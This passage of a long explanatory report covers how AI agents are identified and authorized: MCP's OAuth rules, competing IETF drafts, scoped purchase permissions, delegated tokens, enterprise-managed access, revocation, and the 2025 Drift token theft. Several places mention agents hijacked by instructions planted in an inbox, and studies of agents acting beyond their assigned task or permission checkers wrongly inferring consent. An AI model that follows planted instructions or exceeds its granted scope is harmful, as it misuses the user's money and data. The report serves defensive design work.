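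The method is weaker for programs on a user's computer. In MCP's example document, the browser returns to an address on the computer itself, and the client doesn't authenticate. Another program on Ruth's laptop could present the same identifier and wait at that address for the authorization code. Providers can prevent such impersonation for agents that run on their own servers by publishing a public key in the document and having the agent sign with the matching private key. A private key shipped in every copy of a desktop program would not stay secret for long.

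The July 2026 version also addresses a mix-up in which an agent that connects to several authorization servers might receive a code from a legitimate one and send it to an attacker's. The client must now record the authorization server's name before sending Ruth there. If the response includes a server name, the client must compare it with the recorded one before using the code. If the response has no name and the server hasn't advertised that it includes one, the client may proceed, so the protection is still incomplete. The developers expect to require servers to include the name in a later version.

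Every MCP request also carries the client's name and version. Model Context Protocol's example shows that the client fills in these details itself, so they help with troubleshooting but don't prove the client's identity.

After these changes, authorization in MCP is still optional and uses bearer tokens. The specification also does not cover how the authorization server works. An MCP server can therefore comply fully with the specification and still be unable to tell Ruth's agent from her neighbor's copy of the same product.

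### The competing designs

Most proposals for identifying agents are still IETF drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it but has not yet approved the result.

Tobin South, who led the OpenID Foundation white paper, had already argued for extending OAuth in a co-written research paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The research paper proposes adding two tokens to the one that identifies the user at sign-in. One describes the agent, and the other records that the user has authorized it and within what limits. A service could check the tokens together and trace an action back to a person. The main attraction is that sites could keep their existing sign-in systems. Companies have already spent years finding and fixing weaknesses in OAuth, and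 they would have to repeat much of that work for a new protocol.

Kasselman and colleagues also want to build on existing standards. Their Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, combines workload identity with OAuth. Each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier and short-lived credentials to prove it. It then obtains an OAuth token that lists the agent as the client and Ruth as the subject, and the service must consider both. If the agent asks Ruth to confirm something in its own window, her click doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server turns it into a grant.

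To reach a service that uses a different authorization server, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents the grant to that server, which issues a new token. This works only if that server trusts the one that signed the grant. A company can arrange this trust among the business services it pays for, and MCP's extension for company-managed access is one attempt to make this routine. Such arrangements don't cover Ruth's personal account with the airline.

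AIMS has progressed further than its rivals at the IETF. The WIMSE group adopted it, and in September 2026 the group's own version replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta helped write it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), written at Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Each agent would have an identifier that the platform never reassigns, and a service would establish trust once with the platform's issuer rather than separately with every agent.

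Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, prefers a separate protocol. In *AAuth Protocol* (2026), he observes that an OAuth client traditionally has no identity of its own, since an identifier from Google means nothing at GitHub. Workload identity doesn't help an agent that crosses company boundaries or a tool that runs outside any company. In AAuth, every agent has an identifier tied to a signing key that anyone can look up. The protocol's January version, *Agent Auth Protocol* (2026), already replaced bearer tokens with a signature on every request. In the simplest case, the agent signs a request and the service decides how to respond based only on the agent's identity, with no prior registration. In more complex cases, a "person server" handles the user's consent.

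MCP's web-address identifiers also work with any authorization server, which weakens part of Hardt's argument. But they identify a product, while AAuth gives each agent a key. This is an advantage for the airline, which could recognize Ruth's agent without access to the provider's systems. However, AAuth is a large new protocol, with a draft of more than 160 pages, and it adds a new kind of server that Hardt lists as a high-value target for attackers. Hardt last revised the draft on September 25, 2026, and no IETF group has adopted it.

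In 2025, Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White proposed an unrelated OAuth extension that is also called AAuth. It is for agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where nobody can click through a consent screen in a browser. Ruth might call about her booking and give the agent her name and other personal details. The agent would submit these to an authorization server and receive a token with limited permissions. Rosenberg and White pay particular attention to the danger that a model invents or garbles a detail and so gets access to another customer's account. The design is useful for phone calls, but personal details are weak evidence of identity because criminals can buy or guess them.

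The last approach uses decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials instead of a central identity provider. The holder of a decentralized identifier controls the matching keys, and a verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone. Ruth's bank could sign a statement that it has checked her identity, and Ruth could sign another that lets her agent book one trip. The airline could check both signatures without asking the bank about each booking. South reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol often uses verifiable credentials to sign a user's instructions and approval of a purchase. Similar techniques could let an agent prove that it is authorized without revealing whose agent it is, although combining them with existing standards remains difficult.

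A signature proves only that somebody controls a key. The airline still has to decide which banks, governments or companies it trusts to confirm who that is. The European Union is requiring digital identity wallets that could help, but Otsuka and colleagues note that lawmakers designed them for citizens rather than agents.

| Design | How the service recognizes the agent | How it learns about Ruth | Main difficulty | Status |
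|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with token exchange | The "act" field | The "sub" field | Few rules for chains of agents | Finished standard, with individual drafts that extend it |
| AIMS | A workload identifier and short-lived credential | The "sub" field | Needs trust between the companies involved | Adopted by the WIMSE group |
| Hardt's AAuth | A signature and a public key | A person server | New protocol and new servers | Individual draft, revised September 2026 |
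| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | As an OAuth client | Details she gives in conversation | Weak evidence of identity | Individual draft from 2025 |
| Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials | A signature and a public key | A signed statement from a bank or other issuer | Agreeing on which issuers to trust | Existing web standards, with early uses for agents |

For Ruth's work email, extending OAuth is the most practical choice. Her employer, its identity provider and the mail service already have a relationship, and a token with both "sub" and "act" would need only modest changes to their systems. Ruth also has an account with the airline, so if the airline offered OAuth, she could sign in and approve the agent herself. The agent provider's web address and signing key would identify the software. The newer designs are more useful when no account exists. If the agent also has to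 book a Denver hotel that has no record of Ruth, the hotel can't ask her to sign in and needs some other evidence that the agent is hers.

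## How can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

Suppose the email thread about Denver doesn't mention when the meeting starts, so Ruth's agent has to email the client to ask. It needs a scope for sending mail, but that scope also lets it write to anyone else and attach any file it can reach, so it could send Ruth's contracts to a stranger. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) finds the same weakness in MCP applications that offer an "Always Allow" button for each tool. A user who clicks it so that an agent can email one brochure has also approved every later email, whatever the recipient or attachment.

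Ruth could hardly have predicted the message to the client. *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, lists as one difficulty with agents that the permissions they need may become clear only as they plan and work. If Ruth grants only the permissions she can foresee, the agent gets stuck.

### A permission for one trip

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, let software describe what it wants to do instead of choosing a fixed label. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of a bank transfer, where the request specifies 123.50 euros to Merchant A rather than payments in general. A request for Ruth's ticket might look like this:

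```json
{
  "type": "flight_purchase",
  "locations": ["airline-booking-service"],
  "actions": ["search", "book"],
  "traveler": "ruth",
  "destination": "DEN",
  "earliest_departure": "2026-12-07",
  "latest_return": "2026-12-09",
  "max_total": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "600.00" },
  "max_bookings": 1,
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The standard requires "type" and offers "locations" and "actions" as reusable fields. The airline would have to define the rest. If Ruth approves at 16:00, the permission lasts two hours. It works as follows:

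1. The agent sends the object to the airline's authorization server. It should send it directly, because someone could alter a request that passes through Ruth's browser.
2. The server rejects the request if it doesn't recognize the type or one of the fields.
3. The server shows Ruth the terms. She can approve less than the agent asked for, and the server can add details such as the expiry time.
4. The server issues a token and makes the approved terms available to the booking service.
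5. The booking service compares each request with the terms. It sells the agent a $540 ticket but refuses to sell it one for $740, even if a planted instruction has told the agent to buy it.

The limit on bookings matters because a token doesn't change when the agent uses it. If the airline checked only the price of each purchase, the agent could buy five tickets at $590 each. The airline therefore has to keep count of the tickets it has sold under each permission.

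An agent's access tokens can expire sooner than its permission does. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, and reports that some companies use tokens that last four months. An airline that gives an agent permission for two hours, until 18:00, could issue it a series of short-lived tokens during that time.

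Structured requests could also help with the mailbox. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe software that asks for a medical record without knowing the record's number. The user selects the record on the consent screen, and the server adds the number to the permission. Ruth could select the Denver thread in the same way, but finding the thread was part of the job she gave the agent.

An object in an access request that lists "read" and "delete" as actions and "messages" and "drafts" as data allows all four combinations. If the agent should read messages but delete only drafts, the request needs two objects.

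The main weakness is that each service defines its own types. Another airline might not recognize "flight_purchase", or might apply the $600 to the fare before taxes. There is also no standard way to tell which of two permissions is narrower, because "write" includes "read" in some APIs but not in others. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that servers publish machine-readable descriptions of their types, so that an agent can construct a valid request without prior arrangement. The airlines would still have to agree on what the fields mean before Ruth could use one permission with all of them.

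### Permission as the need arises

When a service refuses a request, Zehavi's draft also lets it return the permission object the agent should ask for. Ruth's agent could start with permission only to search for flights, and request permission to book once it has found one. MCP already allows this with scopes, but with the draft the new request could include the flight and the price.

Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that sits between an AI application and its MCP servers. For each call, it identifies the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and whether the call reads, changes or deletes something. If the call falls within a boundary the user has already approved, ConLeash allows it. Otherwise it offers the user narrower and broader choices, such as this file or everything in this folder, and turns the answer into a rule for later calls. Users can also set absolute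 prohibitions.

On 984 recorded sequences of calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts, though that is a very small group.

Narrow permissions can still add up to something the user didn't want. Ruth might let the agent read the client thread and later let it fill in a form on the airline's site, without realizing that the form now contains the client's name. To address this problem, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that a permission prompt restate what the user asked for, specify the exact action, and describe the combined result.

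If Ruth is away from her computer, the agent can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends a question to her phone. For example, if the only suitable flight costs $740, the agent sends the airline's authorization server a request with a short message about the purchase. The server contacts Ruth's phone, and the agent updates her calendar while it waits. South describes three ways for the agent to get the answer: it can check periodically, the server can notify it that an answer is ready, or the server can deliver the result directly.

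"OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" (Lodderstedt et al.) allows structured permissions in CIBA requests, so Ruth's phone could show the same flight and price that the booking service will enforce. The airline would need a device already linked to her account. If the fare rises to $760 before she responds, the agent has to ask again.

### Checks and limits after approval

A token reflects the rules that applied when the server issued it. Suppose Ruth's employer discovers at noon that someone has planted instructions in her inbox, and wants to stop all agents from sending attachments. Changing the rules for new tokens doesn't affect tokens that agents already hold.

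A company can limit an agent's access with an external policy check. For example, a gateway in front of a mail service can hold each request until a separate policy system allows or denies it. When the company changes a rule in the policy system, the change applies from the next request. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation project, standardizes the messages between the gateway and the policy system, so a company can use products from different vendors. South adds that a gateway can accept a detailed agent token and exchange it for the simple API key that an older system expects. This could let companies limit agents without rebuilding every old application.

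However, AuthZEN doesn't standardize the rules themselves, and the airline has no reason to consult the policy system at Ruth's employer. The approach suits companies that control the services their agents use. These companies may also want to approve an agent's connections for all staff at once.

When the trip agent hands the mailbox search to another agent, it should pass on less access than it has. With token exchange, it has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token, which takes time. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the agent narrow the token itself. Macaroons use a calculation called HMAC, which turns a key and a piece of text into a signature that nobody can feasibly reverse:

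1. The mail service has a secret key *K*. It creates a token with the identifier *id* and the signature *s₀* = HMAC(*K*, *id*).
2. The trip agent adds a restriction *c₁*, such as "only messages from this client". It uses the old signature as the key for a new one, *s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, *c₁*).
3. It gives the search agent *id*, *c₁* and *s₁*, but not *s₀*.
4. The mail service repeats both calculations from *K*. It accepts the token if the result matches *s₁* and the request satisfies *c₁*.

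The search agent can add another restriction by using *s₁* as the key. It can't remove *c₁*, because that would require *s₀*. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without holding the secret key.

Nothing forces the trip agent to add restrictions, and a hijacked one could pass on its token unrestricted. South also considers revocation largely unsolved for these formats, because there is no clear way to cancel copies that agents have narrowed and passed along. Limiting the number of operations a token allows, for example to 20 messages, reduces the damage if revocation is delayed.

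### Signed purchase mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives the parties to a payment signed evidence of what the user wanted, instead of an access token for the booking service. As South describes it, Ruth first signs an Intent Mandate, which might specify a flight to Denver on Tuesday for no more than $600. When the agent finds a flight, she signs a Cart Mandate for that exact purchase. If she has authorized the agent to buy without asking, it can generate the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase meets the Intent Mandate's conditions precisely.

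If Ruth later disputes the charge, the airline and her bank can compare the two mandates. A $740 ticket without her signature on the Cart Mandate would clearly exceed what she authorized. The mandates are less useful if she asked for "a reasonable fare", because the agent then has to decide what is reasonable. They also don't cover the mailbox or the calendar.

### Can people keep up with the requests?

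Most of these methods eventually require an answer from Ruth, who can give only a limited number of careful answers in a day. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The agent took 18 actions in three parts: inbox and calendar work, an airport trip, and tasks after the trip.

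Suppose that a busy agent handles 20 tasks of this size a day, and that one task in four reaches a limit and needs another approval. The middle rows of the table use the proportions of actions that led to prompts in Yan's study:

| Method | Calculation | Prompts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 20 × 6 | 120 |
| Write rules beforehand | 120 × 10.9/18 | About 73 |
| Let a model pass the actions it considers safe | 120 × 10/18 | About 67 |
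| Approve each task and any exceptions | 20 + 5 | 25 |

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they had to approve everything. At that speed, 120 prompts take 16 minutes. If Ruth spends 30 seconds on each of the 25 task-level approvals, she needs 12.5 minutes. She saves little time, but she has fewer decisions to make and more time for each. Approving every action is impossible for some agents, such as South's example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction about a budget into hundreds of API calls within seconds.

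The best evidence that attention declines comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). During an apparently ordinary coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt whose command had been replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ruth would see that many in a morning if she had to approve every action. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting its own product, although its real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

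Those users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these plans are probably poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people read them. This supports asking users to approve whole tasks, provided services then hold the agent to the approved plan.

Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged the same permission differently depending on the task, the environment and how far the access extended. A prompt that gives only a tool's name doesn't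 include those details.

However, fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan's participants either reviewed every action, reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them, or wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Seven of the 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these, those helped by the model blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", but when the agent asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them.

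Yan's study was a simulation with no real money or data at stake, and Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on Ruth to write her own policy. If she sets a rule to "ask", she will have to make the decision later, while she is busy with something else.

### Can software decide for the user?

Software could answer some of the requests by learning what Ruth usually allows. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's answers, along with predictions based on people with similar preferences, and had it predict that person's other answers.

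The model's decisions matched the person's 85.1% of the time. It allowed 15.2% of the requests the person had refused, and refused 14.8% of those the person had allowed. When it decided only the requests for which its confidence was very high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the requests to the person.

These results are less impressive than they look. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on answers of "always" or "never", which leaves out the cases where people wanted to decide again next time. About 69% of the tested answers were permissions, so software that approved everything would have been more accurate than the model was without any of a person's earlier answers (66.9%). Participants also shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and a model that predicts people's choices well will repeat such mistakes.

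Claude Code's auto mode instead judges whether the user authorized an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from normal work at the company and missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because auto mode didn't check some file edits.

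*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) states its main finding in its title. A structured permission like the one for Ruth's flight would therefore help software that approves actions for her, because the software would have to guess less about what she authorized. The airline could also enforce the permission.

### Should a permission include its purpose?

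Suppose the client cancels the meeting an hour after Ruth approves the trip. The agent's mail token remains valid, and the mail service can't detect that the agent no longer needs it. *OAuth Mission* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft, proposes to address this with a permission that covers a whole task. The agent submits the goal, the resources it wants to use and any constraints. The authorization server derives detailed permissions from them, using Rich Authorization Requests, and ties these to the task the user approved.

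A service could then check whether Ruth's task is still active before it accepts a token. It could refuse a request for payroll files if the task was approved for only one email thread and an airline. An investigator could also trace the ticket back to the instruction that led to it, even though the agent used different tokens for email and the airline.

The goal is much harder to check. If the purpose is "arrange my trip to the Denver meeting", the mail service can't easily decide whether the agent should open the client's contract, because the agent might need the contract's rules on travel expenses or might be following a planted instruction. A hijacked agent could attach the correct purpose to its request, so the service would still need separate protection against misuse of access that Ruth properly granted.

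Software can also translate the purpose incorrectly. Ruth may have meant $600 for the flight and hotel together, while the server derives a limit of $600 for the flight alone. South suggests that users approve the plain-language instruction, but Ruth can correct this mistake only if she also sees the resulting limits.

Supporters of the idea reply that this translation already happens. McGuinness, in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, argues that a user approves an objective rather than the authority needed to carry it out, and that many systems let the model infer its own limits. If the purpose is recorded, other people can at least inspect it. But McGuinness has also argued against the proposal, because the authorization server would have to govern tasks, track their progress and keep their records, as well as issue tokens. A separate service for tasks might be a cleaner design.

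People working on such systems are cautious about how much safety a stated purpose can provide. Hingnikar and Aguiar of the identity company Okta state in their presentation *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring a user's intent is not a solved problem. They also quote McGuinness's advice to rely first on containment for agents whose steps nobody knows in advance, and to treat the recorded task more as a governance record than as a safety guarantee. The IETF's OAuth group spent part of this autumn reconsidering old assumptions because of agents, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the proposals under discussion are not accepted standards.

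A detailed description of the task's purpose also discloses information. The airline needs the price limit, the dates and the traveler's name, but it doesn't need to know which client Ruth is meeting. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise authorization servers to share permission details only with parties that need them. The server could therefore keep the full description of the task and send each service only the limits it must enforce.

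## Can all of an agent's connections be managed and cut off from one place?

An employer can't list or end an agent's ordinary OAuth connections from its identity provider, even though employees already sign in to most services through it. When Ruth approves such a connection to her work email, the identity provider records her sign-in but not the connection.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF draft (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), proposes that the identity provider should approve the connection too. It defines a signed grant (ID-JAG) that an agent takes from the identity provider to the service. Okta and other vendors call this arrangement Cross App Access. MCP's version is an extension named Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which its developers declared stable in June 2026.

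### How the employer approves a connection

Suppose the mail service offers an MCP server that supports the extension. An administrator first sets which groups of employees may use the agent with the mail service, and with which scopes. The mail service has to record that it trusts this employer's identity provider. The rest happens without Ruth:

1. Ruth signs in to the agent through her employer's identity provider. The agent receives a signed identity token about her.
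2. The agent sends that token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant for the mail service, using token exchange.
3. The identity provider checks Ruth's group, her role and any other conditions. It then issues the grant, possibly with fewer permissions than the agent wanted.
4. The agent authenticates itself to the mail service's authorization server and presents the grant. The server checks who signed it, whom it is for, whether it has expired, and whether this agent is the one it names.
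5. The server applies its own rules and issues an access token, which the agent uses as usual.

Decoded, the grant might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-identity-provider",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "aud": "mail-authorization-server",
  "client_id": "travel-agent-product",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "jti": "grant-3056",
  "iat": 1796486400,
  "exp": 1796486700
}
```

The grant lasts five minutes and works only at the mail service. The mail service can still refuse it or allow less access than it lists, so the employer's approval doesn't override the service's own policy. The grant can also carry structured permissions, such as the limits on a flight purchase, instead of plain scopes.

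The "client_id" field identifies the product rather than Ruth's copy of it. The draft permits an "act" field to identify the agent itself but doesn't specify how an identity provider should verify the agent or when it should include the field. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft while only one keeps logs that distinguish one agent from another.

### What changes for a company of 500

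If 500 employees each connect an AI application to 12 tools, they click through 6,000 consent screens in total, and another 6,000 if the company adopts a second AI application. With central approval, an administrator sets up 12 connections, and employees see their usual sign-in but no consent screens. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes an engineer at the payments company Ramp, which connected 2,000 employees this way.

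The saving is smaller if some tools don't support the extension. If two of the 12 don't, 1,000 screens remain.

People often approve prompts without reading them, so most of those 6,000 clicks probably protected nobody. But an administrator's mistake now applies to everyone. If the administrator lets agents send mail when they only need to read it, 500 agents get the extra permission, and no employee sees a prompt that might have led them to question it.

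The identity provider is also no longer involved once the agent has its token. The extension controls whether a user can connect an agent to a server and with what scope, but it doesn't inspect the traffic afterwards, according to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026). The company therefore still needs limits and policy checks on each action.

Employees can also bypass the central list, because Anthropic lets them add personal connectors in Claude alongside those their employer provides. An administrator can also leave individual sign-in on for a managed connector. Claude then tries the identity provider first and asks the user to sign in separately if that fails. This keeps people working when the identity provider has a problem, but an employer that wants a dependable cut-off should require the managed route. Some AI applications allow stricter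 control of what employees add. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes lists of permitted MCP servers that apply in its Copilot app, its command-line tool and the code editor VS Code. If the software can't verify a policy, it blocks the server.

### Who supports it

The Model Context Protocol launch post named one identity provider, two makers of AI applications and seven services. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) reports that Claude's enterprise-managed auth moved from beta to general availability on August 24, with three more services.

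| | At launch, June 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications | Claude, including Claude Code and Cowork; VS Code, in preview | Claude generally available |
| Services that work with Claude | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear, Supabase | The same seven, plus Datadog, Notion and Slack |
| Identity providers that work with Claude | Okta | Okta |

In June, Okta (2026) gave a longer list of more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, including Cloudflare, Cursor and Docker, though some may not yet have finished products.

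The bigger obstacle is that few identity providers support the extension. Microsoft has added it to VS Code, but a company that uses Microsoft's own identity provider, Entra ID, can't count on it working. According to Samuel's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, a request filed with Atlassian, nobody had formally tested Entra ID with Atlassian's server. The open-source identity provider Keycloak has an experimental version of the extension. In *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, Tabata and Obuchi (2026) invite people to try it in a test environment but not in production.

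In November Okta began accepting identities from Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026). An agent presents a token from one of those providers, and Okta checks it and issues a short-lived token with only the scopes the agent needs. This helps a company that has just bought another company that uses a different identity provider. The buyer still needs Okta to issue the tokens, and the arrangement covers only resources that Okta protects.

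### Keeping a register of agents

An employer can't cut off an agent it doesn't know about. Companies have a standard for keeping track of people's accounts, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). When Ruth joins, the identity provider uses SCIM to create her account at each service. When she leaves, the provider sends each service a request to deactivate it. Whether her agent's existing tokens then stop working depends on the service.

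SCIM's standard vocabulary includes users and groups but not agents, although engineers have drafted extensions that would add them. Personnel departments record when employees join and leave, but not when agents are created or shut down. Someone may build an agent for a project and later leave the company without shutting it down.

Products for managing agents try to fill this gap. Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes four stages:

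- **Discovery.** A plugin in the browsers that the company manages reports new OAuth connections. Administrators can revoke a connection or register the agent behind it.
- **Registration.** An administrator gives the agent an entry in the company directory and credentials. A named employee becomes responsible for its purpose and access.
- **Authorization.** The administrator lists the resources the agent may request tokens for. Agents that need an old-fashioned password or API key can get it from a vault.
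- **Review.** Access can end on a set date, and owners periodically confirm that the agent still needs it.

Discovery is the weakest stage. A plugin that looks for OAuth connections in managed browsers won't find an agent on Ruth's own phone, or one she gave her password to. When the product was in early access, its documentation also limited it to connections between people and agents, so it didn't cover an agent delegating work to another agent.

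*General Availability* (devicebase, 2026) reports that Microsoft Entra Agent ID became generally available in April. Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in the company directory but no credential. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a "blueprint" holds the credential and obtains tokens for the agents created from it. An administrator therefore has fewer secrets to protect and can stop all of a blueprint's agents from getting new tokens by disabling one credential. But anyone who stole the credential could pose as any of those agents.

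Registers from different vendors can overlap. Okta, for instance, can import agents that run on Anthropic's platform and assign them human owners. A company that uses both Okta and Entra would still have to decide which list is authoritative.

### How quickly does access end?

Cutting off an agent at the identity provider stops it from getting new grants, but the agent may still hold an access token from the service. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked, so they will accept it until it expires.

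Descriptions of the MCP extension disagree on when access ends. According to Anthropic's help page, existing sessions end when the connector's access token expires or is revoked. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation at the identity provider as taking effect immediately across all clients. The help page is the better guide, because none of the five steps above notifies the service that Ruth's access has ended.

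The delay depends on how long tokens last. Parecki and colleagues use a five-minute grant and a 24-hour access token in their example. An agent that received a grant just before the employer cut it off could redeem it just before it expired, and so keep its access for almost 24 hours and five minutes after the cutoff. Tokens that last five minutes would reduce the delay to minutes. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarizes tests of such a setup on Amazon's cloud. After an administrator removed a user's right to an agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and the existing tokens expired in under five minutes. The extra checks added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

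Tokens can be short-lived here without the frequent interruptions they used to cause, because the agent can get another grant without involving Ruth. To make this possible, Anthropic keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider for each user. The service shouldn't issue its own refresh token, so the agent has to go back to the identity provider for continued access, and the provider can refuse.

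Ordinary OAuth connections lack this checkpoint. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Galow, a product lead at WorkOS, warns that refresh tokens can preserve access for days, weeks or months after a company ends someone's sign-in session. Galow recommends SCIM as a partial fix, but says many companies don't deploy it.

### Telling services at once

The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one company notify another of changes. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the events, such as a session ending, a password changing, or a device no longer meeting the company's security rules. The foundation finalized both in September 2025.

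The mail service first subscribes to events from the identity provider. If Ruth's employer suspects that someone has stolen her agent's token, the identity provider ends her session and sends the mail service a signed message with her identifier, the type of event and the time. The mail service verifies the signature and cancels any matching sessions and tokens.

Suppose a thief copies a token at 9:00, the moment the server issues it. Ruth's employer notices at 9:30 and immediately ends her access at the identity provider. If the mail service subscribes to signals, it reacts a minute later.

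| What the thief has | Useful without a signal | Useful with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Access token lasting 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Access token lasting 1 hour | 1 hour | 31 minutes |
| Access token lasting 24 hours | 24 hours | 31 minutes |
| Refresh token from the mail service, with whatever the thief needs to use it | Until someone revokes it at the mail service | 31 minutes, if the service cancels refresh tokens too |

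Signals matter most for long-lived credentials. If the employer took 12 days to notice the theft, signals would make no difference to the tokens in the first three rows, which would have expired long before. They would help only with the refresh token, which the thief would already have used for 12 days.

A signal also only reports an event, and the mail service decides how to respond. It might close Ruth's browser session but overlook a token that her agent obtained separately. CAEP was designed for people's sessions and devices. A message that Ruth's session has ended doesn't specify that the service should stop one agent and leave her other software alone, so the companies involved would have to agree on how to identify the agent.

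Companies that rely on signals may be tempted to issue longer-lasting tokens, which reduce traffic to the identity provider. According to Microsoft's documentation, tokens in its signal-based system, Continuous Access Evaluation, can last up to 28 hours, and some events may not take effect for up to 15 minutes. If a signal fails to arrive, the token can remain valid for more than a day. For an agent that can send mail or spend money, using both signals and tokens that last minutes would be safer.

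### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. They gave Drift's owner, Salesloft, access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records, and at other services.

According to findings by the security company Mandiant, which Salesloft later published, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used the tokens to extract data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18, and estimated that the theft might affect more than 700 organizations. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of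 Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

The attackers therefore had up to 12 days. No customer's employee had to click on anything, and Salesforce received valid tokens from an app that its customers had approved. Access tokens that expired after five minutes wouldn't have helped much, because the attackers could get new ones.

Cutting off Salesforce did not contain the whole breach. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Each customer then had to work out which services were connected to Drift. With a central list of connections, they would have known in minutes, and a shared revocation message could have reached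 the email accounts at the same time as Salesforce.

Such a message could not have stopped all of the damage. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of customer support cases. Revoking Drift's access did not disable these tokens, so Cloudflare replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

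With ID-JAG, Drift would have had no refresh tokens from Salesforce to lose, and each customer could have stopped new access at its own identity provider. But an agent provider that uses ID-JAG may instead hold a refresh token from the identity provider for each user. This might make a theft worse, because that one token can be used to get grants for every service the employer has approved. The thief would also need the agent provider's own credentials, but someone who has broken into its systems may well find them. Tying tokens to a key in separate hardware would make stolen tokens harder to use.

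### Who could do this for a private person?

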